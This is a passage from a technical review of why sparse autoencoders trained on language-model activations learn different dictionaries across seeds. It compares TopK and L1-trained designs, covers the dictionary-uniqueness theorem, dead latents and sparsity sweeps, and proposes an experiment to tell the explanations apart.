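| 0.58 to 1.00 | 83.3% | 8.28 |

In one pair from the top bin, both latents respond to "births" in Wikipedia category tags. In a pair from the bottom bin, one responds to mathematical markup and the other to the start of code blocks in Go and Rust. The bins in between are less clear-cut. In one pair, both latents respond to the word "yellow" and GPT-4.1 gave their descriptions 9 out of 10, but their cosine is below 0.58, too low to count as shared under the usual threshold.

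So for most of the dictionary, when the vectors agree, the explanations do too. This suggests that the TopK score of 0.818 reflects latents that a researcher would describe in much the same way in either run. However, the ten strongest activations can look alike even if two latents differ on weaker ones, and the same language model wrote and judged the descriptions. Song and colleagues also ran the test only on TopK autoencoders, so it provides no evidence about how they rank against other architectures.

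### The uniqueness theorem

The theoretical argument starts from a problem in signal processing, which is to recover a dictionary of unknown vectors from data made of sparse combinations of them. If the dictionary has more vectors than the data has dimensions, many dictionaries can generally reproduce the same data. But if each input may use only a few vectors, there may be just one dictionary that works.

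The argument needs a property called the spark condition. Call a code $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its entries are nonzero. A dictionary satisfies the spark condition at sparsity $k$ if no two different $k$-sparse codes produce the same output:

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,z = W_{\text{dec}}\,z' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z, z'.$$

For example, suppose a dictionary contains $e_1$, $e_2$ and their midpoint $e_3 = (e_1 + e_2)/2$. One unit each of $e_1$ and $e_2$ gives the same output as two units of $e_3$, so the condition can hold at $k = 1$ but fails at $k = 2$. More generally, two $k$-sparse codes differ in at most $2k$ entries, so the condition holds exactly when any $2k$ decoder vectors are linearly independent. This is possible only if $2k$ is no larger than the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, $k = 20$ is well within this limit, but the largest value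 in the Pythia sweep, $k = 640$, cannot satisfy the condition because $2k = 1280$.

Song and colleagues rely on a theorem that Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* The theorem applies to data built from a dictionary of $F$ vectors that satisfies the spark condition, using a sufficiently varied set of $k$-sparse codes. Any dictionary of $F$ vectors that reproduces the data exactly, using at most $k$ vectors per input, is the same as the original up to the order and scale (including sign) of its vectors.

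The proof is easiest to follow for $k = 2$. Suppose that runs A and B both reconstruct the data exactly. The inputs for which A uses latents 1 and 2 all lie in the plane spanned by those two decoder vectors. B also uses two latents for each of these inputs, perhaps with different pairs for different inputs. But B has a limited number of pairs, so given enough inputs, at least two must use the same pair. Two inputs that point in different directions determine a plane, so this pair in B spans the same plane as latents 1 and 2 in A.

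The same holds for every pair in A. The spark condition makes all of A's planes different, and B has only as many pairs as A has planes, so every pair in B must span one of them. Each latent in B spans two of A's planes when paired with two different partners, so it lies on the line where those planes meet. Under the spark condition, two of A's planes meet in a line only if they share a latent, and the line then runs along that latent. Every latent in B therefore points along a latent in A.

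The counting step determines how much data the proof needs. There are $\binom{F}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ latents. To be sure that $k$ inputs from one set in A land on the same set in B, the proof takes $k\binom{F}{k}$ inputs from that set. Over all sets this makes

$$N = k\binom{F}{k}^2.$$

The theorem can be applied to autoencoders without knowing a true dictionary, because run A's dictionary and codes can be used instead. If two TopK runs both reconstructed the activations perfectly, and the codes were varied enough, the runs would have learned the same latents. In the 2025 version of their paper, Song and colleagues went further and wrote that TopK training "directly optimizes for the mathematical prerequisites" of the theorem. In the more careful 2026 version, they present the prerequisites as sufficient conditions and treat a high PW-MCC on a language model as evidence of approximate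 consistency, not a guarantee.

### How far real training meets the premises

The theory favours TopK on the sparsity premise, which TopK meets by construction because no input can use more than $k$ latents. An L1-trained autoencoder has no such cap, so it meets the premise only if $k$ is at least the largest number of latents active on any input, which may be well above its L0.

The spark condition does not distinguish the designs. Song and colleagues derive it for TopK from what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding a $k$-sparse code and encoding the result returns the same code. If two different $k$-sparse codes decoded to the same output, the encoder would have to map that output to both codes, which no function can do.

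However, the exact round-trip property is out of reach for an ordinary TopK autoencoder that has more latents than its input has dimensions and a $k$ of at least 2. Take an input made from latents $i$ and $j$, with activations $z_i$ and $z_j$. The encoder's score for latent $j$ is

$$w_j \cdot (z_i e_i + z_j e_j) + b_j,$$

and it has to equal $z_j$ whatever the value of $z_i$. This requires $w_j \cdot e_i = 0$ for every other latent $i$, and $w_j \cdot e_j = 1$. Decoder vectors for which such encoder vectors exist must all be linearly independent, and more than $d$ vectors in $d$ dimensions cannot be. The 2026 version asks only for an approximate round trip, but the proof uses the exact one.

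This weakens the argument only slightly, because the spark condition is easy to satisfy. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, note that almost every matrix with at least $2k$ rows satisfies it. A randomly drawn dictionary would satisfy it with probability 1. The dictionaries of L1-trained autoencoders almost certainly satisfy it too, so the condition does not depend on TopK training.

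TopK runs have disagreed where the true features violate the condition, as in the synthetic experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. The 20 crowded features in that experiment violate it because any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent.

The theorem of Hillar and Sommer also assumes that the reconstruction error is zero, and on language-model activations it never is. Garfinkle and Hillar extended the result to noisy data. If every input is reconstructed to within a small error $\varepsilon$, the recovered vectors differ from the true ones by at most

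$$C\,\varepsilon,$$

after reordering and rescaling, where $C$ depends on the dictionary and the codes. Agreement therefore degrades gradually and does not collapse at the first imperfection. But the bound holds only for $\varepsilon$ below a limit, and $\varepsilon$ refers to the worst-reconstructed input, not the average one. $C$ grows when different sets of latents span nearly the same subspace, and no efficient way to compute it in general is known. Even checking the spark condition for a given dictionary is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is likely to exist. Song and colleagues do not estimate whether their autoencoders fall within the limit.

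An L1-trained autoencoder fits this premise less well than a TopK one. Shrinkage leaves some error even if training goes perfectly, whereas nothing in the TopK loss keeps the error above zero. But shrinkage alone does not change the directions of the decoder vectors, so this advantage does not necessarily make the TopK dictionary more consistent.

The premise about varied codes is the hardest to meet. For $k = 20$ and 16,384 latents, the formula of Hillar and Sommer gives about $10^{133}$ inputs, whereas the Pythia autoencoders were trained on $5 \times 10^8$. Garfinkle and Hillar require inputs from far fewer sets of latents, as few as one set per latent, but their bound is still about $10^{71}$ inputs. Both bounds are sufficient but not necessary, and in simulations of small cases Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of theirs was usually enough. The size of the bounds therefore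 doesn't refute the argument, but it does mean that the theorem gives no guarantee for any autoencoder trained on a language model.

Which codes occur probably matters more than how many occur. Garfinkle and Hillar require that the sets containing a given latent share only that latent. A feature that never occurs without a certain companion fails this requirement. The data then determine the plane that the two features span, but not the first feature's direction within it. Text must contain many such features, since references to a particular court, for example, rarely occur outside legal writing. This would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents from different runs cover similar subspaces with different vectors.

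Runs P and Q in the previous section show the same problem. Q could replace P's two vectors with two others in the same plane because no input combined either feature with anything outside that plane. If some inputs had combined one of the features with something outside the plane, Q would have needed three latents for them, which is more than $k = 2$ allows.

Even if all these premises held, the theorem would describe only runs that reach a perfect solution, and Hillar and Sommer leave open under what conditions training converges to one. This is a serious gap when comparing seeds, because even if only one dictionary has zero error, training from different starting weights could still stop at different imperfect ones.

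The theorem also gives no reason to expect L1 training to be inconsistent. Song and colleagues say that extending their guarantees to L1-penalised autoencoders would require new techniques, because the number of active latents varies and the encoder is imperfect. They cite a 2024 result by Yuchen Sun and Kejun Huang, who proved a form of uniqueness for dictionaries learned by minimising the L1 norm together with a volume term. Ordinary L1-trained autoencoders use a different loss, but the result shows that uniqueness can be proved without a hard cap on active latents.

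### A synthetic dataset with 16 features

Researchers can use synthetic data to check whether training finds the unique dictionary when one exists. Song and colleagues drew 16 random feature vectors in 8 dimensions and generated 50,000 inputs, each a sum of three randomly chosen features with coefficients from a normal distribution centred on zero. They trained TopK autoencoders and autoencoders with an L1 penalty, all with 16 latents, using five seeds for each type. The TopK autoencoders used $k = 3$, so both their width and their $k$ matched the data. Song and colleagues found that recovery of the features or agreement between seeds is worse when either setting is wrong.

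With $F = 16$ and $k = 3$, there are 560 possible triples of latents. Hillar and Sommer proved that when codes are drawn at random, $k + 1$ inputs from each set of latents are enough. That is four per triple here, and the experiment's 50,000 inputs supply about 89 on average. Their general formula gives $3 \times 560^2 = 940{,}800$ inputs, almost 19 times as many as the experiment used. The spark condition also holds, since six random vectors in 8 dimensions are linearly independent. The data therefore have a unique 3-sparse dictionary, and the open question is whether gradient training finds it.

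TopK training came close to recovering the true vectors, scoring 0.97 on a measure that Song and colleagues calculated in the same way as PW-MCC, but against the true vectors instead of another seed. If every latent matched equally well, each would be about 14 degrees from its true direction. The L1-trained autoencoder's score peaked at 0.72 during training and then fell to 0.63. For both designs, the final PW-MCC between seeds was close to the recovery score.

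The score of 0.63 is close to chance. Two unrelated dictionaries of this size would also score around 0.6, because vectors in 8 dimensions often match closely by accident. By this measure, the final L1-trained dictionaries were no more similar to the true dictionary, or to each other, than random vectors would be.

The L1-trained autoencoder in this experiment did not recover the dictionary at all, so the experiment does not show that L1 training recovers a dictionary less consistently than TopK does. The learned dictionaries differ between seeds because the runs missed the true features, which are what they would have had in common. The peak of 0.72 hints that training found some structure and then lost it, although 0.72 is not far above chance either.

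The setup may have put the L1-trained autoencoder at a disadvantage. About half the coefficients are negative, and a ReLU latent cannot have a negative activation. A ReLU autoencoder therefore needs two latents with opposite decoder vectors for each feature that takes both signs, or 32 latents for 16 features, and this one had 16. The proof by Song and colleagues uses a TopK encoder that keeps the scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so 16 latents are enough. They do not state whether the TopK autoencoder in this experiment did the same. If it used a ReLU, as TopK autoencoders usually do, then both designs had the same disadvantage and only TopK did well despite it.

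Sparsity is another possible reason. The TopK autoencoder had the correct number of active latents from the start, whereas an L1 penalty has to be tuned to reach it. Song and colleagues report neither a penalty sweep nor an L0 for this experiment. Repeating the experiment with non-negative coefficients and several penalties would show whether L1 training fails on such data in general.

The L1-trained autoencoders on Pythia scored 0.474, which is lower than the 0.63 on synthetic data but well above the roughly 0.15 that two unrelated dictionaries of 16,384 latents would score in 768 dimensions. They learned many of the same latents from different seeds, so the failure on synthetic data does not explain why they scored so far below TopK.

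## Why the two rankings disagree

Song and colleagues found TopK autoencoders more consistent than L1-trained ones, while Gerasimov and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Their experiments differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result, including the language model.

| | Song and colleagues | Gerasimov and colleagues | Paulo and Belrose |
|---|---|---|---|
| More consistent design | TopK | L1-trained | L1-trained |
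| Model for the comparison | Pythia-160M, layer 8; Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | GPT-2, layer 7 | GPT-2 |
| Latents | 16,384; 65,536 | 16,384 | 36 per dimension |
| Training tokens | 500 million | 1 billion | not stated for GPT-2 |
| Help for dead latents | none for TopK, none described for L1 | auxiliary loss | not described |
| L1 penalty | activation times decoder length | activation, with decoder length fixed at 1 | not described |
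| Sparsity | most consistent setting of each design | similar L0 | controlled, method not described |
| Measure | PW-MCC | share recurring in at least 95% of runs | strict shared fraction |
| Seeds | 3; 2 | not stated for L1 | not stated for GPT-2 |

Some of these differences favour TopK, some favour L1, and several are too small to reverse a ranking. Dead latents are the most promising explanation for the disagreement.

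### Dead latents

PW-MCC averages over every latent in the dictionary, so latents that never fire count as much as those that do. Song and colleagues' histogram of matched cosines for the L1-trained autoencoder on Pythia peaks at zero, which they attribute to dead latents. Unrelated vectors would match at about 0.15, so the peak is presumably in the lowest bars and not at exactly zero. The TopK histogram leans heavily towards high values. They also found more dead latents in the L1-trained and JumpReLU autoencoders than in the TopK and Gated ones, but they give no counts.

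The L1 penalty can itself produce dead latents. An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, describes the penalty as "killing off features before they find a useful direction". Early in training, a latent still points in a nearly random direction and explains little of the activation when it fires. If the penalty outweighs this benefit, training lowers the latent's pre-activation until the ReLU sets it to zero on every input. Neither term of the loss then depends on the latent's weights, so the latent stays dead. A TopK latent can die too, but its loss has no term that penalizes it just for being active. Song and colleagues phased in the L1 penalty over the first 5,000 steps, which gives latents some time to find a useful direction, but those steps are only 2% of training.

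How many dead latents would it take to explain the L1 score? If a share $f$ of the latents is dead, the average is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = (1 - f)\,m_{\text{live}} + f\,m_{\text{dead}},$$

where $m_{\text{live}}$ and $m_{\text{dead}}$ are the mean matched cosines of the two groups. Suppose that live latents match at 0.85 and dead ones at the chance level of 0.16. The L1 score on Pythia was 0.474, so

$$f = \frac{0.85 - 0.474}{0.85 - 0.16} \approx 0.55.$$

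About 55% of the dictionary would have to be dead, though this share depends on the assumed cosines. If live latents match with a cosine of only 0.70, 42% is enough. If the dead latents learned something before they died and match at 0.33, like the poorly matched latents in Paulo and Belrose's TopK runs, the required share rises to 72%. On Gemma, the chance level is about 0.10 because the vectors have 2,304 entries. A dead share of 37% would then bring 0.85 down to the reported 0.572.

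None of the studies that compare the two designs reports PW-MCC for live latents only. For TopK on Pythia, we can estimate it from Song and colleagues' table, which groups matched latents by firing rate. Averaging the groups, weighted by size, gives about 0.83, barely above the 0.818 for the whole dictionary. At least 53% of the L1-trained autoencoder's latents would have to be dead for its live latents to reach that value.

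A share that large is possible, since about 44% of the latents in Braun and colleagues' L1-trained GPT-2 autoencoder had died by the end of training. But Song and colleagues write of "several dead features" in the L1-trained dictionary, which would be an odd way to describe more than half of it.

The runs of Gerasimov and colleagues indirectly support this. The group describes its auxiliary loss for dead latents as part of its general setup and mentions no exception for L1. The loss seems to have worked, because only 0.3% of the 16,384 latents in the L1-trained dictionary were unstable at an L0 of 62. Dead latents stuck at their random starting directions would count as unstable, so there were at most about 50 of them. The two groups' L1-trained autoencoders may therefore have differed by thousands of dead latents.

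The Pythia results suggest that dead latents are not the whole explanation. A stronger L1 penalty usually produces more dead latents, yet the L1 score on Pythia was highest at the strongest penalty Song and colleagues tried. Any loss from extra dead latents must have been smaller than the gain in agreement among the others. On Gemma, the score was highest at a penalty in the middle of the range. Beyond that point, the loss from extra dead latents may have outweighed the gain, but this is a guess without counts of dead latents.

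The L1-trained dictionary also has many latents that fire very rarely. They would stay in the average if only latents that never fire were left out, but a stricter cutoff would remove them. A comparison of only live latents would have to use the same cutoff for both designs and preferably report results for several cutoffs.

### What the choice of measure can explain

Simple bounds show that the two groups' L1-trained autoencoders differed in how consistent their dictionaries were, so differences in measurement alone cannot explain the disagreement.

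The L1-trained dictionaries were more consistent on GPT-2 than on Pythia, even allowing for the different measures used. On Pythia, the mean cosine similarity was 0.474, so at most 68% of the latents could have had a counterpart above 0.7. A larger share would have raised the mean even if all the other latents had scored zero. On GPT-2, 81.0% of the latents had a counterpart above 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs, so at least 77% had one in an average pair of runs. Gerasimov and colleagues matched latents to their nearest neighbours, while Song and colleagues matched them one-to-one, but this choice made almost no difference where researchers tried both.

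By the same kind of calculation, the TopK results don't contradict each other. The cosine groups that Song and colleagues report imply that between 54% and 83% of their TopK latents on Pythia had a partner with cosine similarity above 0.7. The average in the main GPT-2 experiment was about 75%, which is within that range. Both teams may have trained similarly consistent TopK autoencoders, in which case most of the disagreement would come from the L1 autoencoders.

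The two measures could still rank close designs differently, because PW-MCC increases with how far a match exceeds 0.7 and a shared fraction doesn't. But the mean cosine equals the area under the curve of the shared fraction against the threshold, from 0 to 1, so a design whose curve is higher at every threshold also has the higher mean. Gerasimov and colleagues found the L1-trained autoencoder ahead at every threshold they tried. They plotted the share of stable latents, which is a slightly different curve, so this is not a proof, but L1 would probably also have scored higher on GPT-2 under PW-MCC.

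### The other architectures

If the sparsity mechanism determined consistency, designs with similar mechanisms should have similar scores, and each design should rank about the same across models. The two groups tested eight designs between them. The GPT-2 column gives the share of stable latents at an L0 between 58 and 64. The other columns give PW-MCC.

| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 |
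|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 | 52.3% |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 | not tested |
| Matryoshka | 0.627 | 0.584 | not tested |
| P-Anneal | 0.611 | 0.573 | not tested |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 | 62.0% |
| L1-trained ReLU | 0.474 | 0.572 | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | not tested | not tested | 71.6% |

Four designs appear in both the Pythia and GPT-2 columns. Their order on GPT-2 is the reverse of their order on Pythia, except that TopK and BatchTopK tie on GPT-2. The disagreement therefore includes JumpReLU, which does poorly on Pythia but beats TopK on GPT-2.

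JumpReLU is also the hardest architecture to explain by mechanism alone. Between Pythia and Gemma its score rose by 0.25, from near the bottom to second place, while TopK fell slightly. Song and colleagues call it an exception and offer no explanation. On Pythia, JumpReLU had many dead latents, and its matched pairs formed two distinct clusters when plotted by similarity and firing rate. Fewer dead latents on Gemma could explain the rise, but Song and colleagues report no firing rates for the Gemma runs.

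Gated autoencoders are trained with an L1 penalty, yet they came third on Pythia and fourth on Gemma. Paulo and Belrose also found them more consistent than TopK on GPT-2. An L1 penalty alone therefore doesn't make an autoencoder inconsistent, even in the setup where the plain L1-trained design came last. On Pythia, the Gated and TopK designs both had few dead latents. Song and colleagues describe dead latents for four designs. The two with few dead latents scored 0.818 and 0.737, while the two with many scored 0.495 and 0.474. This is a small sample from one model, but the gap is wide and in the expected direction.

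P-Anneal starts with an L1 penalty and gradually shifts it toward a count of active latents. It scored well above plain L1 training on Pythia and almost the same on Gemma. Song and colleagues conclude from the Gemma results that designs that control L0 directly consistently beat those with an L1 penalty. However, the Gated autoencoder, which uses an L1 penalty, scored 0.703, higher than the Matryoshka autoencoder's 0.584. The Matryoshka autoencoder used the same batch-wide limit on L0 as BatchTopK but also had to reconstruct the input from nested sections of its dictionary, and it scored about 0.15 lower than BatchTopK on both models.

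On GPT-2, HierarchicalTopK had 19 percentage points more stable latents than TopK. It nests sets of active latents, whereas the Matryoshka design nests sections of the dictionary. This difference may explain why HierarchicalTopK increased agreement and the Matryoshka design reduced it, but no group has trained both on the same activations.

The small gap between TopK and BatchTopK in Song and colleagues' runs may be due to incomplete training. They note that BatchTopK's score was still rising when training ended. On GPT-2, with twice as many training tokens, the two designs had practically identical scores.

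These results make it unlikely that consistency depends mainly on the choice between L1 and TopK. The same mechanism can rank high in one setup and low in another, and adding a term to the loss can change consistency as much as switching mechanisms does.

### The form of the penalty and the choice of sparsity

The two groups also used different L1 penalties, although both have the same best solution. A decoder vector $e$ equals $c\,u$, where $c$ is its length and $u$ is a unit vector. A latent with activation $z$ then adds $(zc)\,u$ to the reconstruction. Song and colleagues penalize the latent by $z\lVert e\rVert = zc$, while Gerasimov and colleagues fix $c$ at 1 and penalize it by $z$. Both penalties equal the length of the latent's contribution, so whichever of two dictionaries has the lower loss under one penalty also has the lower loss under the other.

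Training can still take a different path to a solution under each form. A step of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one, so when the length is free to vary, latents with long decoder vectors change direction more slowly. This might affect how many latents die or which local optimum a run reaches. Neither group compared the two forms, and there is no obvious reason to expect a large effect in either direction.

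Penalty weights from different papers are not comparable either. Multiplying both the input activations and the latents' activations by $s$ multiplies the squared error by $s^2$ but the penalty only by $s$, so a weight of 0.06 is mild for large activations and severe for small ones. How sparse Song and colleagues' best L1-trained autoencoder was therefore can't be determined from the weight alone.

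The ranking depends on the range of settings searched, even though comparing each design at its most consistent setting is fair in principle. Song and colleagues' most consistent TopK setting on Pythia was $k = 20$, while Gerasimov and colleagues tested no value below 32. Since TopK autoencoders agree more when $k$ is small, this difference favours TopK in Song and colleagues' ranking. It can't explain the reversal, because on GPT-2 the L1-trained design was more consistent than TopK even at $k = 32$.

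The L1-trained autoencoder might have been at a disadvantage if its strongest penalty still left hundreds of latents active. Song and colleagues took both search ranges from earlier benchmark work, so the ranges may well cover similar values of L0. A plot of PW-MCC against L0 for both designs would show whether they do.

### Model, layer, training length and seeds

All the comparisons that favour L1 used GPT-2, and both that favour TopK used other models, so the ranking might depend on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues provide a partial check, for TopK only, because they also trained it on Pythia-160M and Gemma. With 16,384 latents at layer 7, they found that 51.3% of latents were stable and 6.2% unstable on Pythia, compared with 44.7% and 8.0% on GPT-2. Using Pythia therefore probably helped TopK, but only by a few percentage points.

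No such check exists for L1, where the model could matter more. Ignoring the biases, doubling an activation vector doesn't change which latents TopK selects. Under an L1 penalty, a latent switches on only if its overlap with the vector exceeds a fixed amount, so more latents stay off when the vector is short. If the length of a model's activation vectors varies a lot between tokens, it could therefore disturb L1 training while leaving TopK mostly unaffected. Rescaling the whole dataset, as Gerasimov and colleagues did, doesn't remove this variation. Nobody has tested whether this variation affects consistency.

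The choice of layer also matters, but the two groups used similar depths on the small models, layer 7 of 12 in GPT-2 and layer 8 of 12 in Pythia. For TopK on Gemma, they used the same layer and width. In that setting, Gerasimov and colleagues found 48.2% of the latents stable and only 2.4% unstable, which is consistent with the high PW-MCC of 0.790.

Training length is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement. Song and colleagues used half as many tokens as Gerasimov and colleagues but smaller batches, so they trained for about 244,000 steps, compared with 122,000. More training increases agreement between seeds for every design they tested. Stopping early would change the ranking only if one design was much further from its final level of agreement than the other. BatchTopK is the only design they single out as unfinished.

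The number of seeds is unlikely to matter much either. Using only two or three seeds makes a PW-MCC noisier but doesn't bias it. With fewer runs, the L1-trained autoencoder's score on GPT-2 might have been too high by chance, but probably by much less than its 29-point lead.

### Which design the 30% figure describes

The best-known number in this debate, the 30% overlap on Llama 3 8B, is for TopK SAEs, as Paulo and Belrose make clear in the 2026 version of their paper by writing "Llama 8B TopK SAEs". In the same passage of their 2025 preprint, they wrote only "the Llama 8B SAEs", which left the architecture unclear. Song and colleagues, in their own 2025 preprint, cited the number as the overlap "for Standard SAEs", meaning L1-trained ones. Their 2026 version still quotes the number but no longer attributes it to Standard SAEs.

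The 30% and 0.80 figures both describe TopK autoencoders. Misreading the 30% as an L1 result makes it seem that two independent groups agree on the ranking, so the evidence looks more lopsided than it is. The 30% figure also doesn't represent TopK in general, because it comes from a single, very wide dictionary and a strict matching rule.

Dead latents do not seem to explain the low overlap between Paulo and Belrose's TopK runs on Pythia. They say that only a few latents rarely fire, but about 35% of all latents had no counterpart in any of eight other runs. So TopK can be inconsistent even when nearly the whole dictionary is in use.

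### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The easiest test uses the saved dictionaries from the Pythia runs, so it needs no new training. One could run held-out text through each autoencoder, count how often each latent fires, and recompute PW-MCC without the dead latents. Dead latents would explain the reversal if the L1-trained autoencoder's score rose from 0.474 to above 0.83, but almost none of it if the score stayed near 0.5.

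An intermediate result would require new runs, because removing dead latents after training isn't the same as preventing them. When half of a dictionary's latents are dead, the live ones reconstruct the same activations with half the capacity, so they may have learned different features.

The new experiment would train L1 and TopK autoencoders on both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, each with and without the auxiliary loss for dead latents. All runs would have the same width, number of tokens and data order, with the L1 penalty tuned so that L0 equals $k$. Three seeds per configuration would make 24 runs. Song and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in under two days on a single A100, so the whole set should take less than 48 GPU-days, plus time to tune the penalties. The results should include the number of dead latents, PW-MCC with and without them, and the shared fraction at several thresholds.

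If dead latents explain the disagreement, L1-trained autoencoders should be more consistent across seeds than TopK on both GPT-2 and Pythia with the auxiliary loss, and less consistent where many latents die without it. If the language model explains it, L1 should lead on GPT-2 and TopK on Pythia, with or without the auxiliary loss. If TopK's advantage on Pythia came from unequal sparsity, it should disappear once L0 is matched, even without the auxiliary loss. If L1 leads in all these runs although few latents die in any of them, the next step would be to test the form of the penalty by repeating the Pythia runs with decoder lengths free to vary.

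## How the number of active latents changes consistency

On GPT-2, both TopK and L1-trained autoencoders were less consistent across seeds when more latents were active. Sweeps of $k$ on two Pythia models show the same decline. Song and colleagues argue that consistency peaks at an intermediate sparsity, and that too few active latents also reduce it. Most of the sweeps that show only a decline did not include settings sparse enough to reveal a peak.

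### Sweeps in which consistency falls

Paulo and Belrose varied $k$ in their TopK runs on Pythia-160M and kept width and training length fixed. The shared fraction fell as $k$ rose, as their 2025 preprint had already reported. They plot the results but give no values in the text. The mean cosine similarity of matched latents also fell under both one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching, so the decline does not depend on the 0.7 threshold or the matching rule.

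Paulo and Belrose also use the sweep to argue that feature absorption is not the main cause of seed dependence. Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent already covers them. For example, a latent for words starting with L may stay off on "lion" if another latent responds to "lion" itself. They write that "absorption increases when sparsity is decreased", and conclude that absorption cannot explain why overlap falls as $k$ increases. The argument works only if "sparsity" means the number of active latents, so that a smaller $k$ brings more absorption but also more overlap. If it has its usual meaning, absorption and seed dependence would both rise with $k$, and absorption could still be the main cause. They found no absorption in their own autoencoders, but note that the available test was not tuned for MLP outputs.

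On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share of latents fell from 61.9% at $k = 32$ to 56.0% at 48, 52.2% at 64 and 49.9% at 80. Doubling $k$ from 32 to 64 therefore lowered the share by about 10 percentage points. In the L1-trained autoencoders, the share fell from 81.0% at an L0 of 62 to 76.4% at 91, or about 8 points per doubling of L0. This estimate is crude because it uses only two L1 settings, but it suggests that the two designs lose consistency at similar rates from very different starting levels.

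JumpReLU's consistency hardly changed. Its stable share was 62.4% at an L0 of 29, 62.0% at 58 and 60.2% at 93, a drop of about 2 points as the number of active latents more than tripled. Its unstable share was lowest at the middle setting (3.4%, against 4.9% and 3.8%). It isn't obvious why JumpReLU differs from TopK and L1-trained autoencoders, which both became less consistent. Its activations jump as TopK's do, and its number of active latents varies as it does in L1-trained autoencoders.

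### Pythia-70m at k = 64, 128 and 256

Lim and colleagues tested much larger values of $k$ relative to the size of the model. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on activations after layer 3 of Pythia-70m, a six-layer model whose activation vectors have 512 entries. They used three seeds for each of three values of $k$, and trained each of the nine autoencoders on 1 billion tokens of the Pile in about 30,500 steps. They initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and included an auxiliary loss for dead latents. As before, a latent is stable if it has a match in both other runs, and live if it fires at least 100 times on the held-out text.

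| $k$ | Never fire | Live | Stable, all latents | Stable, live latents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17% | 97.3% | 64.2% | at most 66% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 89.4% | 55.7% | at most 62% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 21.4% | 3.4% | about 16% |

From $k = 64$ to $k = 128$, the share of all latents that are stable drops by 8.5 points, close to the loss per doubling on GPT-2, although "stable" is a weaker condition with three seeds. The upper limits in the last column are calculated from the other columns, assuming that every stable latent is live. If that is nearly true, the drop among live latents is only about 4 points, and much of the drop in the full dictionary comes from latents that rarely fire.

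The next doubling lowers the stable share by 52 points. Lim and colleagues checked three simple explanations for this and rejected them all. Dead latents account for some of the drop, but leaving them out raises the stable share only to about 16%. The 0.7 threshold might be too strict at $k = 256$, so they set a separate threshold for each $k$ from the similarity between unrelated latents. This raised the share of matched latents at $k = 256$ from 1.0–4.4% to 12.6–15%, still far below the 66–84% at the smaller values. The third explanation was near-duplicate latents within a dictionary, but their share was close to 0% at every $k$.

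These checks show that the live latents disagree at $k = 256$, but not that the number of active latents is the direct cause. The runs look more like a training failure than a further step in a gradual decline. More than two thirds of the latents never fire, despite the auxiliary loss, even though a larger $k$ should leave fewer dead latents because it lets more of them into the top $k$, where they receive a gradient. The roughly 1,750 live latents fill almost all of the 256 places on each token, so the average live latent is active on about 15% of tokens, which is hardly sparse.

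All nine runs used the same learning rate, and Lim and colleagues don't report reconstruction quality for the different values of $k$, which would help show whether training worked. Excluding the dead latents doesn't resolve this, because the live ones trained as a dictionary only a fifth of the intended size. The results at $k = 64$ and $k = 128$ are better evidence about ordinary autoencoders.

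Within a single dictionary, latents that fire often tend to be more consistent. But when $k$ is raised in the sweep, the average latent fires more often and consistency falls, so a high firing rate is not enough to make a latent reproducible.

### The evidence for a peak

Song and colleagues argue for an intermediate optimum mainly from a synthetic experiment. They drew 40 random feature vectors in 8 dimensions and built 50,000 inputs, each a sum of eight randomly chosen features with random coefficients. They trained TopK autoencoders with 40 latents at every even $k$ from 2 to 16, with five runs at each value. The autoencoders recovered the true vectors best at $k = 8$, the number of features in each input. Recovery fell sharply below that value and more gradually above it.

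The experiment measures recovery, but the question here is whether runs agree with each other. Agreement and recovery were close in the earlier synthetic experiment with 16 features, where $k$ matched the data, but they could differ when $k$ doesn't match. Song and colleagues state in their main text that PW-MCC falls when $k$ is too small or too large, yet their appendix describes a high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction as a warning sign that $k$ is too small. If PW-MCC can be high when $k$ is too small, agreement may keep rising as $k$ falls below the true sparsity, even while recovery gets worse.

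The choice of 8 dimensions also prevents the uniqueness theorem from explaining the peak. At sparsity 8, the theorem requires every set of 16 dictionary vectors to be linearly independent, but any nine vectors in 8 dimensions are dependent. Almost any eight vectors form a basis and can reproduce every input exactly, given suitable coefficients. With an ideal encoder, nearly every dictionary would therefore have zero error once $k$ reached 8. A real TopK encoder has only one linear step and cannot find all those coefficients, which may be why training still favoured some dictionaries over others.

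The experiment also can't show whether the true sparsity or the number of dimensions determines the position of the peak, because both are 8. Whatever the true sparsity, the active latents cannot span the whole space when $k < 8$ and have more freedom than they need when $k > 8$. The range of possible scores is also narrow. By a rough calculation, 40 random vectors in 8 dimensions would score about 0.7 against the true dictionary by chance. Repeating the sweep on the earlier data, which has three active features in 8 dimensions, would avoid most of these difficulties, since six random vectors in that space are linearly independent. A peak at $k = 3$ would then be clear evidence that the true sparsity matters.

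Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence. Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings for each design, and the table gives the most consistent one. Whole numbers are values of $k$ or target L0, which ranged from 20 to 640. The other numbers are penalty weights, where a larger weight means a sparser autoencoder.

| Design | Best setting on Pythia-160M | Best setting on Gemma 2 2B |
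|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 (sparsest) | 80 |
| BatchTopK | 20 (sparsest) | 80 |
| Matryoshka | 20 (sparsest) | 80 |
| JumpReLU | 40 | 40 |
| Gated | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| P-Anneal | 0.025 (sparsest) | 0.025 (sparsest) |
| L1-trained ReLU | 0.06 (sparsest) | 0.03 |

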